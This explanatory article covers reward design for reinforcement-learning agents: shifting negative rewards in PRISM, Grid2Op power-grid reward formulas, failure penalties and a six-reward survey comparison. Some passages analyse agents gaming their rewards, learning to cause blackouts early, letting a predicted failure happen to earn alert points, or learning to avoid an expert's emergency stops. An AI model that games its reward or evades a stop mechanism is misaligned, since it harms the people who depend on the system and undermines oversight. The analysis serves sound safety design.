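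The shift is also safe for an infinite discounted sum. Adding k to every reward raises every policy's return by the same amount, k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If k is 10 and γ is 0.99, each return rises by 1,000. PRISM's new discounted queries can therefore handle penalties this way. The shift is safe for a long-run average too, because it raises every policy's average by k.

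The shift can change which option scores best when runs differ in length. Suppose a damaged device can return to service in two ways. A quick repair takes two steps at −2 each, totaling −4, and a slow one takes six steps at −1 each, totaling −6, so the quick repair is better. If we add 2 to every step to remove the negative numbers, the quick repair earns 0 and the slow one earns 6, because the slow repair collects the bonus six times instead of twice. Any shift above 0.5 reverses the ranking, and making all the rewards non-negative requires a shift of at least 2.

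This explains why Norman was right to reject rescaling in 2014. The user wanted the best total on the way to a final state, and longer routes would have collected the added amount more often. Norman gave a different reason, that a negative reward lowers the total while its rescaled version raises it, but that is also true over a fixed horizon, where rescaling does no harm. Collecting the added amount more often in longer episodes can also distort the training of agents that can end an episode early.

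If runs have a known maximum length, we can make them all equally long. In the repair example, the device would wait in a "finished" state until step six. That state originally has a reward of 0, so after the shift its reward must be 2. The quick repair then totals 0 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 and the slow one totals 6, which restores the original order. In PRISM, this means replacing the reachability query with a cumulative one and adding the reward for the finished state.

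### Adding up gains and penalties separately

Parker suggested two reward structures for the Markov chain in Mark's question. One, named "pos", holds the gains, and the other, "neg", holds the penalties written as positive numbers. PRISM's query language allows arithmetic on results, so a single query can compute the expected total of each and subtract the second from the first. The answer is exact because the expected value of a difference equals the difference between the expected values.

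Both totals must be finite, so for a reachability query the system must be certain to reach the target. If there is any chance that it won't, PRISM defines the expected reward as infinite, even when every reward is 0, and the subtraction becomes infinity minus infinity. This is a problem in reliability models, where a device may break down permanently before it finishes its task. Making permanent failure one of the targets avoids the problem.

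In an MDP, the method can give an answer that no policy achieves. Suppose that a device can run in one of two ways:

- At full power, its expected gain is 10 and its expected penalty is 9, a net result of 1.
- At reduced power, its expected gain is 4 and its expected penalty is 1, a net result of 3.

Reduced power is the better choice. But if PRISM computes the gain and the penalty separately, it returns a highest possible gain of 10, from full power, and a lowest possible penalty of 1, from reduced power. Subtracting the penalty from the gain gives 9, three times the best result the device can achieve. The user who asked about MDPs in 2014 had already noticed that PRISM could not maximise the difference between two reward structures.

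The figure of 9 is still an upper limit, so if it were too low for the operator's purposes, no policy would be good enough. The method also works for any single policy, because an MDP with a fixed policy is a Markov chain. A user with a few candidate policies can compute the net result of each and pick the best. Checking every policy soon becomes impractical, because two actions in each of 12 states allow 2¹² = 4,096 policies, even if the agent's choice depends only on the current state.

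### Keeping the running total in the model

Parker's other suggestion was to add a state variable that records the reward collected so far. An instantaneous query can then read this total at the end of the period, and PRISM allows negative values in that type of query. This works in MDPs as well as Markov chains, without separating gains from penalties.

The drawback is that the variable can make the model much larger. It needs a lowest and a highest value, and the model may need a separate copy of each state for every value in that range. Over a year of 8,760 hours, whole-number rewards between −10 and +1 give 96,361 possible totals, from −87,600 to 8,760. For a device with 12 states, that means up to about 1.2 million combinations, which is often manageable, but the approach is infeasible for a grid with billions of states.

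In return, the model contains the whole range of possible outcomes, not just their average. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) uses a commuting example to show why this can matter. Driving to work takes 33 minutes on average, the lowest of any option, but 71 minutes in heavy traffic. The train gets the commuter there within 40 minutes 99% of the time. To find the policy most likely to meet a deadline, the paper stores the time used so far in the state, just as Parker's variable stores the reward.

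Their construction is smaller because all their numbers are positive. A commuter who has passed the deadline can never get back under it, so one value, "too late", covers every time past the deadline. With both positive and negative numbers, a device that has dropped below its limit may recover, so the model has to track exactly how far below it is.

### Asking for costs, probabilities or limits

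The simplest solution is often to leave gains out. In *Rewards & Properties Expressions*, Sarwar (2024) wanted to use negative rewards for acceleration in a model of an autonomous vehicle. Parker recommended entering acceleration as a positive cost and having PRISM minimise it.

When an objective counts only costs, something must stop a policy from minimizing them by doing nothing. For example, a car that never moves has no acceleration cost. In a reachability query, PRISM rules out this policy by assigning an infinite cost to any policy that might not reach the destination. A power router has no destination, so its costs must include the loss of service; otherwise, switching it off would give the lowest cost.

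If the aim is only to avoid failure, a model checker can compute the probability of failure without any rewards. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of checking whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is below 0.1. For failures that are events rather than states, the PRISM manual recommends adding a small module that records whether the event has happened. In an MDP, the user can ask for the policy with the lowest probability of failure.

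Such a query usually needs a time limit. If one policy has a 0.001% chance of failure every hour and another has a 0.01% chance, both are certain to fail eventually, so a query without a time limit gives the same result for both. Within a year, their probabilities of failure are about 8% and 58%. Even with a time limit, the probability of failure does not show how long a failure lasts, so an outage of one hour counts as much as an outage of a month. A reward of 1 for each hour of failure accounts for duration, and minimising its total gives the policy with the fewest expected hours of failure.

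UPPAAL Stratego can handle safety before cost. An example in UPPAAL's *Syntax of Strategy Queries* first computes a strategy that always keeps the system safe, then minimises expected cost among the actions that this strategy permits. Failure needs no penalty because the agent cannot choose an action that could lead to it. But this only works if failure can be avoided with certainty. The power router's data router has about a 10% chance of breaking within a year whatever anyone does, so if such a breakdown counts as unsafe, no safe strategy exists.

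A multi-objective query is more flexible. We can use it to look for a single policy that maximizes one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Hensel and colleagues list such queries among Storm's features. In the example with full and reduced power, we could maximize the expected gain while keeping the expected penalty to at most 5. The best policy chooses between the two power levels at random with equal probability, which gives an expected gain of 7 and an expected penalty of 5.

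Varying the limit also finds the correct answer, which separate optimisation missed. Each extra point of permitted penalty adds only 0.75 points of gain, so the net result is best at the lowest possible limit, 1, where the device always runs at reduced power and nets 3. Gains and penalties are both non-negative here, so this method satisfies the sign rule.

The limit in these queries applies to an average, so a policy that averages 5 points of penalty may still have an occasional terrible year. Operators may prefer to restrict the probability of a terrible year, but this is much harder to compute when there are several totals that can each rise and fall. Piribauer and Baier cite a proof that, without a time limit, no algorithm can solve every problem of that kind.

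## How are rewards for running a whole grid written?

Grid2Op accepts negative rewards, so designers of grid agents can penalize a blackout directly. Most designers write the reward in two parts, a formula for each step of operation and a separate value for the end of the episode. A survey by van der Sar and colleagues tabulates the rewards of more than a dozen agents, many of them competition entries. Nearly all of these rewards include a special value for game over, and two add a bonus for completing the episode. Some also penalize illegal actions, such as trying to switch a line that is out for maintenance.

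The step reward makes it easier to trace a blackout back to its causes (the credit assignment problem), but the designer has to define a healthy grid numerically.

### What the agent earns at each step

The 2019 competition's reward adds up a score for every line. If ρ is a line's loading, its score is

1 − ρ² if ρ is below 1, and 0 otherwise.

An empty line scores 1, a line at half its limit scores 0.75, and a line at 0.8 of its limit scores 0.36. Because the score falls faster as a line fills up, the agent does best by spreading the flow across lines. Two lines at half their limits score 1.5 together, while one at 0.1 and one at 0.9 score 1.18.

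The comments in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.l2RPNReward* describe a different formula, the sum of squared margins, where a line's margin is 1 − ρ. A line at ρ = 0.8 would score 0.04 under that formula, but the code computes 0.36. The two formulas also rank grids differently. With squared margins, the two half-full lines would score 0.5 and the uneven pair 0.82, so an agent trained on the described formula would prefer the grid with a line close to its limit.

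The 2019 reward has two flaws. It gives a disconnected line a full score of 1, as in the teaching notebook's exercise. It also gives every overloaded line a score of 0, although a loading of 1.5 is far more dangerous than one of 1.01. The team that came third in a 2020 competition fixed the second flaw by subtracting 50 × (ρ − 1) for each overloaded line, so a line at 1.01 scores −0.5 and a line at 1.5 scores −25.

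*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a method that simulates each candidate action two steps ahead and compares the costs. The cost grows with the square of a line's overload and with how long the line has been overloaded. If a simulated step ends the episode, the cost is infinite. An infinite cost works for ranking actions, but not as a reward for an agent that learns from average returns. Any policy with even a tiny chance of failure would have an average return of minus infinity, so good and terrible policies would get the same score.

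A second family of rewards looks only at the line with the highest loading, ρₘₐₓ. The most common version is

2 − ρₘₐₓ if ρₘₐₓ is below 0.95, and 2 − 2ρₘₐₓ otherwise.

When the highest loading reaches 0.95, the reward drops from 1.05 to 0.10. The reward falls as much at that threshold as it does while the loading rises from 0 to 0.95, so 0.95 functions almost as the limit. The jump also suits these agents, because most of them do nothing until the highest loading passes an activation threshold, and the median threshold in the survey is 0.95. An agent with that threshold starts to act just when its reward has dropped, and a successful action restores nearly a full point at once. The drawback is that the reward depends only on the most heavily loaded line, so a grid with one line at 1.2 earns the same as a grid with five lines at 1.2.

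The winners of the same 2020 competition ignored line limits and rewarded efficiency:

(total load ÷ total generation) − 0.9.

The difference between the two is energy lost as heat in the lines, and a heavily loaded grid loses more. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2023) used a similar reward for this reason in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization*. However, this reward would vary only between about 0.05 and 0.085 on a normal grid, where losses range from about 1.5% to 5% according to *Reward*, a page of the Grid2Op simulator's documentation. It is also an indirect measure of overloading, since one short overloaded line may hardly change the losses of the whole grid.

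The winners of the 2022 competition used an exponential:

exp(−u − 0.5 × number of disconnected lines).

If no line is overloaded, u is the amount by which ρₘₐₓ exceeds 0.5, or 0 if it doesn't. Otherwise, u is the sum of the loadings of the overloaded lines. The reward is therefore 1 when every line is connected and at most half full. It approaches 0 as loadings rise or more lines are disconnected, but is never negative. One line loaded to 1.01 gives a reward of 0.36, and two such lines give 0.13.

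This formula accounts for both things the 2019 reward missed. Each disconnected line multiplies the reward by about 0.61, so when nothing is overloaded, disconnecting a line increases the reward only if it lowers the highest loading by more than 0.5. Disconnecting a single overloaded line still increases the reward, as long as its flow doesn't overload another line.

The table compares the formulas for a grid in which one line has the loading shown and every other line has a loading of 0.5 or less. For the two margin rewards, it gives only that one line's share of the total.

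| Step reward | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line margins | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Line margins with overload penalty | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.5 | −25 |
| Maximum loading | 1.2 | 1.06 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −1 |
| Exponential | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The formulas impose their main loss of reward at different line loadings. With the maximum-loading reward, the big drop comes at 0.95, before any line is over its limit. With the exponential reward, it comes at 1. With the overload penalty, most of the loss comes well above 1.

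The 2022 winners built their agent on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022) note that the reward in those games is 0 until the end, when a win gives 1 and a loss gives −1. They thought a frequent reward was easier to design for a grid than for a board game.

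When their search reaches a new grid state, it estimates the state's value by assuming the present reward will continue. This is reasonable over a few five-minute steps, unless something unexpected happens. In their tests, this estimate worked better than one learned by a neural network. But the reward only guides the search. The agent then picks the action that let the search keep the grid running for the most steps.

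### Combining several aims

Operators also care about cost and how often they have to intervene, and some designers include these aims in the reward. The third-placed team in another 2020 competition added up four terms, with weights of 200 for staying away from overloads, 30 for low operating costs, 20 for staying close to the grid's standard topology, and 3 for spare line capacity. These weights don't show how much each aim matters, because a term that varies widely can dominate even with a small weight. A 2024 design in the survey gave 70% of the weight to cheap generation and 30% to low average loading. Its weights are easier to interpret because both terms lie between 0 and 1 as long as no line is overloaded.

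The agent that won the 2023 competition combined the maximum-loading reward, which never exceeds 2, with a bonus of 4 for every step on which it did nothing. Doing nothing while a line is at 1.5 earns −1 + 4 = 3, whereas an action that brings the maximum loading down to 0.8 earns only 1.2. Doing nothing therefore almost always earns more on a single step. The agent has a reason to act only because it would lose the rewards of many later steps in a cascade, so this design depends heavily on its ability to look ahead.

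Outside Grid2Op, some designers count only costs. In *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward is

−(energy losses + λ × violations),

where the violations are breaches of voltage limits and of the rated power of lines and substations. The losses include the renewable energy that the grid could not accept. The weight λ determines how much energy the agent may waste to avoid a breach.

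*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Energy Consumption in Smart Grid Systems* (2026) describes a similar reward with λ = 100 and cuts off every reward at −100 and 100 to keep the numbers stable. This limit makes training easier to manage, but a violation term of 1 is enough to bring the reward to −100, so the reward does not distinguish that violation from one ten times as large. One competition team in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues documented a similar floor, at −10, to avoid "fear" in the agent, although the team's code did not match this description.

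No formula has become standard. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) lists six rewards from earlier work, from a count of survived steps to the four-part sum. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) uses an automated search to choose the formula. The search scores each formula by the operating cost of the agent trained with it, averaged over 16 four-week scenarios not used in training. The designer still has to decide what counts as a good result, but no longer has to guess which step reward will produce good behaviour.

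### What a failure costs the agent

The agents in the survey receive a reward between 0 and −300 at game over. Because step rewards also differ widely in size, a fairer comparison is the number of ordinary steps an agent needs to earn back the penalty.

The table below shows this comparison for a grid of 20 lines, with one line at 0.8, the others at 0.5, and losses of 2%. Some designs divide the margin reward by a number n, assumed here to be the number of lines.

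| Value at game over | Reward for each step | Ordinary steps that earn as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 for surviving, or scaled line margins | 0 |
| −0.5 | Line margins divided by n | 0.7 |
| −1 | Line margins divided by n | 1.4 |
| −1 | Energy efficiency | 12.5 |
| −10 | Maximum loading | 8 |
| −10 | Maximum loading, plus 4 for doing nothing | 2 |
| −20 | Cheap generation and low average loading | More than 20 |
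| −200 | Line margins with overload penalty | 14 |
| −300 | Maximum loading | 250 |

A penalty of −200 in one design and a penalty of −1 in another are thus each equivalent to roughly an hour of normal operation. Only the −300 penalty is much larger, at almost 21 hours. The two designs that use it also give a reward of 500 for completing the episode.

Even a value of 0 can act as a penalty, because game over ends the episode and the agent loses everything it would have earned afterwards. If V is the return the agent could expect from that moment on had the grid survived, and P is the value it receives at game over, then the failure costs it

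V − P.

Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step, the discount factor is 0.99 and the end of the episode is far away. V is then 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A failure reduces the agent's return by 100 if P is 0, by 101 if P is −1, and by 400 if P is −300. A small penalty hardly matters here, since almost all of the loss is future reward. With a discount factor of 0.999, V rises to 1,000, and a penalty of −300 adds only 30% to the loss.

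The margin reward in Grid2Op relies entirely on this effect. Its code returns 0 on the last step of every episode, whether the agent completed it or caused a blackout. The two outcomes differ only in the total reward the agent received before that step.

Giving a blackout a value of 0 stops working near the end of an episode. With ten steps to go, V is only about 10, so the agent loses a tenth of what it would have lost earlier, even though the blackout is just as bad for the people without power. An explicit penalty of −300 fixes this, because the agent still loses about 310 for a late blackout.

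A completion bonus also discourages late failures, but discounting leaves it with little effect early in a long episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 500 points is worth about 28 points one day before the end of a week-long episode of 2,016 steps, and less than a millionth of a point at the start. The bonus is discounted less at early steps if training counts only the steps on which the agent is active, which may be a small part of the week.

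All this assumes that an ordinary step earns a positive reward. Adding a positive constant to every step favours longer runs, which was a problem in the repair example but is what a grid operator wants. If each step earns a negative reward instead, as in the smart-grid formulas, V is negative and a game over worth 0 would improve the agent's return, which is one way a badly chosen penalty can backfire.

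### Grid2Op's reward library

Users of Grid2Op can write their own reward or choose one of about 20 that come with the simulator. According to the documentation, these include:

- **Survival:** a fixed amount per step, or a single reward at the end for the share of the episode that the agent completed.
- **Line flows:** the margin reward from 2019, a linear version that counts only connected lines, and a reward that falls when lines come close to overloading.
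- **Structure:** penalties for lines that could be reconnected but are still out, for distance from the original topology, and for "bridges", lines whose loss would split the network.
- **Cost:** the cost of generation, or of redispatch and energy losses.

The small test grid with 14 substations uses RedispReward by default. Under this reward, the agent receives a penalty for every megawatt of redispatch and for energy lost in the lines. Users can set the penalty per megawatt and the reward at game over, which is −10 in the documentation's example. Of the library's rewards, RedispReward is the closest to the score used in the L2RPN competitions.

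The library also includes the score itself, with a warning not to train on it. The score measures the cost of operating the grid, so an agent that maximised it would learn to run the grid as expensively as possible. A reward called N1Reward has a similar problem, but its documentation has no such warning. It simulates the loss of a chosen line and returns the highest line loading that would follow. This is a useful check of N-1 security, but the number rises as the grid becomes less secure, so anyone training an agent on it would need to reverse the sign first.

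Grid2Op can also calculate several rewards at every step, but the agent learns from only one of them and the simulator reports the others. A designer could, for example, train an agent on line margins and watch whether its redispatch costs rise. To make the agent learn from several rewards, the designer must combine them into a single sum, and Grid2Op has tools for weighting and rescaling the parts. In the competitions, entrants could train on any reward, but the organisers calculated the score separately, using a method entrants could not change.

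Some agents test actions in simulation before choosing one. By default, Grid2Op uses the same reward for these tests as for the real steps, but the user can choose a different one. For example, an agent could learn from a reward based on operating costs and screen its actions with one based on line loading.

### A reward for warning operators

An agent that can't prevent a blackout may still be useful if it warns the control room in time. In the 2021 competition, agents could raise an alarm and say which of three areas of the grid was in danger. They had an "attention budget" to stop them from raising alarms all the time. A newer reward, AlertReward, instead penalizes the agent for unnecessary warnings.

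It works with the opponent that some competitions use to attack lines. Before an attack, the agent can send an alert for a line, which means that it expects trouble if the opponent disconnects that line. The simulator then waits to see whether the grid survives the next 12 steps, or one hour. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* sets these default values:

| Outcome after an attack | Alert sent | No alert |
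|---|---|---|
| Grid survives the hour | −1 | +1 |
| Blackout within the hour | +2 | −10 |

The agent receives another 1 for completing the episode. The reward is 0 on all other steps, including when a blackout occurs with no attack in the hour before it. An alert for a line that the opponent never attacks therefore does not reduce the reward.

These values imply a level of risk at which the agent should send an alert. Let p be the probability of a blackout within an hour if the opponent disconnects the line. The expected rewards are

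with an alert: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

without an alert: −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p.

The first is higher when 14p is greater than 2, so the agent should send an alert if the chance of a blackout is above 1 in 7, or about 14%. Rewards after that hour don't affect this choice, because the alert changes nothing on the grid.

The threshold of 1/7 comes from the points lost by each kind of mistake. A needless alert loses 2 points (−1 instead of +1) and a missed blackout loses 12 (−10 instead of +2), so the threshold is 2/(2 + 12). An operator who wanted a warning at a risk of 1 in 20 could change the −10 to −36. A missed blackout would then lose 38 points, and the threshold would be 2/(2 + 38), or 1/20.

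If the opponent attacks several lines, the code bases the reward on the share of those lines for which the agent had sent an alert. An agent that had sent an alert for one of two attacked lines receives 0 if the grid survives and −4 if the grid fails.

In the table, an agent that has sent an alert receives 2 if a blackout follows and −1 if the grid survives, so it scores 3 points higher if the grid fails. Because the agent also controls the grid, it could cause the blackout it predicted.

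The later rewards that the agent gives up when the grid fails can offset this. If the grid survives, the agent can still earn 1 for completing the episode and 1 for each later attack that it survives without an alert. Without discounting, the completion reward and two such attacks would exactly match the 3 points, and a third attack would make survival the better choice. Late in an episode, there may not be enough attacks left, and discounting makes the later rewards smaller. An agent that learned from AlertReward alone could therefore sometimes gain by letting the grid fail.

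Combining AlertReward with a reward for each step of operation largely removes the incentive to let the grid fail. With the maximum-loading reward, an agent receives 1.2 per step when the maximum loading is 0.8, so three more steps of normal operation are worth more than the 3 points gained from a failure. Only a failure in the last few steps could still increase the total reward, and a separate game-over penalty of more than 3 points would prevent that too.

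The 2023 competition also scored alerts together with grid operation. In its scoring code (RTE, 2023), operation counts for 60% of the score, alerts for 25% and renewable energy use for 15%. An agent that correctly predicts a blackout but lets it happen gains points for the alert but loses them on operation, the largest part of the score.

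## When do penalties for failure backfire, and which rewards have worked best?

A penalty for failure backfires when it is smaller than the total penalty for keeping the grid running. Suppose the grid is under stress, each step has a reward of −1, and the episode has 100 steps left. If the agent keeps the grid running to the end, it gets a total of −100. If it causes a blackout on the next step, the episode ends and it gets only the penalty for failure, say −10. The blackout gives the agent 90 more points, so training pushes it towards causing one.

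### How an early blackout becomes the best policy

Discounting makes this trap smaller but doesn't remove it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 100 steps are worth

−(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹) = −(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ −63.4,

so the penalty has to exceed about 63 to deter an immediate blackout. Without discounting, it would have to exceed 100. In general, if each step costs c points and n steps remain, the penalty must exceed

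c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

The threshold rises in proportion to c. If the agent loses 5 points per step instead of 1, the threshold is about 317, so a penalty of 100 that works on an ordinary day fails on a bad one. The agent then has the strongest incentive to black out the grid when it is hardest to run. In Lerousseau's four-substation example, doing nothing for one step earned a reward of about −2.47. If every step of a long episode earned that, the blackout penalty would have to exceed 247.

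A well-trained agent may avoid the trap because it can relieve the stress within a few steps and incur little penalty afterwards. An untrained agent can't do this yet, so it may settle on quick blackouts, which end its episodes too soon for it to discover anything better.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) demonstrates the effect on a simulated pendulum. When the program minimises costs and the simulation can end early, a false optimum appears, a solution that beats all similar ones only because it stops the simulation and avoids further costs. The two remedies are a large enough penalty on the final step and an "alive bonus", a fixed amount added to every step that doesn't end the episode. A bonus of 1.5 would turn the −1 in the example above into +0.5, so surviving longer would increase the total reward.

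Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, give the same warning for power grids. If penalties build up at every step, they argue, an agent may learn to crash the system early to stop its reward from falling further. They recommend a reward that is positive on most steps, never strongly negative, and limited in size. Theirs is 0 for an illegal or erroneous action and otherwise

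(MaxLoss − Loss) ÷ MaxLoss,

where Loss is the cost of the energy lost in the grid and MaxLoss is what it would cost to lose everything the generators produce. Both contain the same electricity price, which cancels out and leaves

total load ÷ total generation.

This is the ratio that the winners of a 2020 competition used, but without their subtraction of 0.9. Leaving out the subtraction makes the formula mainly a reward for survival, with a small extra for efficiency. On a grid that loses 2% of its energy, a step earns 0.98 points with the new formula and 0.08 with the old one. At a discount factor of 0.99, the rest of a long episode is worth 98 points with the new formula and 8 with the old one, so a blackout that earns 0 loses the agent about 12 times as much reward under the new formula. Cutting losses from 4% to 2% adds only 0.02 points per step with either formula.

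Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues used this reward in all their experiments, on a grid with five substations. They varied what the agent observes and whether an opponent attacks lines, but did not train an agent on a mostly negative reward for comparison. So their warning is based on the arithmetic and on results like those from the pendulum.

A bias towards short or long episodes can also come from the learning algorithm. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that detects this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first task, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in the second, so it should stop at once. An algorithm that always prolongs episodes does well on the first task and badly on the second. Its score would be misleadingly high on a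 grid benchmark that counts the steps survived.

### What price does a penalty put on failure?

Even a penalty that deters deliberate blackouts leaves the agent free to take risks. Two competition designs give −300 for a blackout and +500 for completing the episode, a difference of 800 points. Suppose an action gains 30 points in step rewards but adds Δp to the probability of failure. Without discounting, and counting only the two final values, the action is worth taking if

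30 > 800 × Δp,

that is, if the added chance of failure is below 3.75%. With the maximum-loading reward, 30 points is what the agent gains by keeping the highest loading 0.1 lower for 300 steps, or 25 hours. Few operators would accept a risk of almost 4% for that.

The true threshold is lower for most of the episode, because a blackout also loses the agent the step rewards it would have earned later. With a week left at 1.2 points per step, those rewards come to about 2,400 points. The total loss is then about 3,200 points, and the threshold falls to 0.9%. It rises towards 3.75% as the episode nears its end. A designer can also start from the acceptable risk. If a gain of 30 points should justify no more than a 0.1% chance of a blackout, the agent has to lose 30,000 points when one happens.

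The L2RPN score bases the penalty for failure on energy. *Beyond Scripted Search* defines the cost of each step before a blackout as the cost of the energy lost in the lines plus any changes to generation. For each step after the blackout, until the scenario ends, the cost is that of all the electricity consumers would have used, at the price of the most expensive generator. Suppose a grid supplies 250 MW and all energy has the same price. Avoiding 10 MW of redispatch for an hour saves 10 megawatt-hours (MWh). A blackout with a week left loses 42,000 MWh, so the saving justifies an added blackout risk of about 0.02%. With an hour left, a blackout loses only 250 MWh, and the same saving justifies an added risk of 4%. The score therefore also penalizes late blackouts lightly, only because the scenario is about to end.

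Discounting makes a failure count for less the further away it is. Suppose the agent receives 1.2 points per five-minute step, the discount factor is 0.99 and the penalty for a blackout is −300. An immediate blackout loses the agent 420 points, 300 from the penalty and 120 from lost future rewards. The discounted loss is 372 points if the blackout is an hour away and only 23 if it is a day away. One extra point now would therefore offset a 0.24% chance of an immediate blackout, or a 4.3% chance of one a day later. It would outweigh even a certain blackout more than about 50 hours away.

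A completion bonus 8,000 steps away, at the end of a four-week episode, is also worth almost nothing with a discount factor of 0.99. Even with 0.999, a bonus of 500 points shrinks to 0.17, less than the reward for one ordinary step. Agents trained with 0.99 can still learn to avoid many blackouts because an overloaded line disconnects within minutes. But they tend to neglect the danger of a reconfiguration that looks good now and leaves the grid vulnerable the next evening.

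### Rare failures and misplaced aims

A reward that depends only on the final outcome makes credit assignment especially hard. *Beyond Scripted Search* includes an example from robotics, with ten tasks for a pair of simulated hands. Agents rewarded only for success succeeded 1.4% of the time on average, compared with 91.8% for agents given the best automatically designed rewards, which also measured progress towards the goal.

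The problem also grows as the agent improves, because it fails less often. If an agent fails in one of every 1,000 four-week episodes, collecting ten failures takes about 10,000 episodes, or 80 million steps. One response is to train more on difficult cases, as the 2020 winners who rewarded efficiency did. They chose episodes more often if the do-nothing baseline and their own agent had done badly on them. Another response is to train against an opponent that disconnects lines. This produces many more failures, but what the agent learns may not carry over to a grid without attacks. In experiments by van der Sar and colleagues, the standard agent survived 87% of the steps on such a grid, while a version trained against an opponent survived 58%.

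An agent can also do well on its training signal while failing at its job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies an agent that an expert can halt with an emergency stop. In one test, each stop ended the episode, and the additional reward used for further training was always 0. The agent still learned to avoid stops, because a stop removed all the reward it could have earned later. But this loss outweighed every other part of its objective, and its success rate on the task collapsed.

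The remedy changes how the algorithm estimates the value of the last step. Normally the estimate is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, r + γV(s′), but if the episode has really ended, it is just r because nothing follows. After an emergency stop, the study's algorithm keeps the γV(s′) term, so the estimate still includes future rewards even though the episode ends. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of ending truncation, as opposed to termination.

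The same distinction applies to grids, where a blackout is a termination but a time limit or an operator's precautionary takeover is not. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues cut off each training run after three days. The grid is still running then, so an estimate that treats the cut-off as a failure would be wrong.

Some aims are hard to express as a formula. *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration for Real-Time Optimal Power Flow* (2026) uses a large language model to score how well the agent's behaviour meets operating requirements written in ordinary language. This score supplements a reward based on the physics of the grid. The model scores only some steps, and each score applies until the next one. If it scored every 50th step and each step lasted five minutes, an action just before a new score would receive a score based on what the agent did about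 four hours earlier. Any error in the scores also becomes part of what the agent learns to maximise, which is a reason for the human calibration in the title.

### Large penalties and the survey's comparison of six rewards

Large penalties can make the value of a state hard to estimate. If an agent has a 5% chance of failing, and failure scores −300 while success scores +500, the standard deviation of the final reward is about 174 points. Most useful actions change the step reward by a fraction of a point, so their effect is hard to detect against this variation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common algorithm among grid agents, trains its value estimate to reduce the squared error, so an error of 300 points counts 90,000 times as much as an error of 1 point.

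Designers also worry that a large penalty will lead to inaction, the "fear" that one competition team wanted to avoid. Acting is dangerous early in training. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, a basic learning agent kept the grid running for 89 steps on average, while the do-nothing baseline lasted 847. A larger penalty would discourage acting even more at this stage. But an agent that learned never to act would still fail, on average, about a tenth of the way through the episode.

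van der Sar and colleagues compared six rewards under the same conditions. They trained PPO agents on Grid2Op's 14-substation grid, with and without an opponent, using five random seeds for each reward. The discount factor was 0.99, and each agent had 133 possible actions and acted only when a line's loading passed 0.95. A fixed rule reconnected lines when a simulation showed that this would help. The researchers used 80% of the episodes for training, kept 10% for testing during development, and ran the final comparison on the remaining 10%.

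The table shows the averages, including one that appears only in the published version of van der Sar and colleagues' paper. "Completed" is the share of episodes that the agent finished, and "survived" is the share of time steps before a blackout.

| Reward | No opponent in training or test: completed / survived | Opponent in training only: completed / survived | Opponent in both: survived |
|---|---|---|---|
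| Line margins, −0.5 for failure | 78.6% / 87.3% | 35.4% / 57.9% | 5.7% |
| Line margins, −300 for failure, +500 for completion | 81.0% / 89.1% | 21.1% / 44.9% | 5.7% |
| 1 for each step survived | 78.4% / 87.8% | 48.0% / 68.7% | 5.5% |
| Maximum loading, −300 for failure, +500 for completion | 74.8% / 86.1% | 26.2% / 46.1% | 5.9% |
| Energy efficiency, −1 for failure | 71.6% / 84.5% | 35.8% / 57.2% | 5.5% |
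| Exponential | 75.6% / 86.5% | 58.2% / 74.2% | 6.0% |

van der Sar and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward had a minimal effect on final performance. This is a fair reading of the first column, where survival ranges only from 84.5% to 89.1%. A constant reward of 1 per step did about as well as formulas that measure every line. With five seeds per reward, differences of one or two points could easily be chance.

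The last column is weak evidence about the rewards because the task was almost impossible. No agent completed an episode against the opponent. The survey cites other researchers who found that disabling certain lines leaves the network almost inoperable, and it suggests repeating the experiments with a more balanced opponent.

The middle column doesn't fit the conclusion. Survival ranges from 44.9% to 74.2%, and the two rewards with −300 and +500 have the lowest rates. The first two rows give the most direct comparison because they use the same step reward. Adding the large final values raised survival slightly, from 87.3% to 89.1%, for agents trained without an opponent, but reduced it from 57.9% to 44.9% for agents trained with one. Survival probably fell in the second group because agents facing the opponent almost never complete an episode, so they repeatedly receive the −300 but hardly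 ever the +500. The two best rewards in this column both lie between 0 and 1 and have no separate penalty for failure, much as Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues recommend.

The results show no sign that the large penalty made the agent act less often. Under the opponent's attacks, the agent with the penalty used about 98 different substation configurations, compared with 91 for the agent without it. These counts measure the variety of actions rather than their frequency, so they are only indirect evidence.

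The survey doesn't recommend a single best reward. The agent that combined its best design choices used line margins with the large final values on the grid without an opponent, and the exponential reward on the grid with one. With the original reward restored, completion fell from 94.0% to 92.6% without an opponent, and survival fell from 8.6% to 7.9% with one. The drop in completion is probably noise, because removing another supposed improvement, training that starts with easier settings, raised completion to 97.2%.

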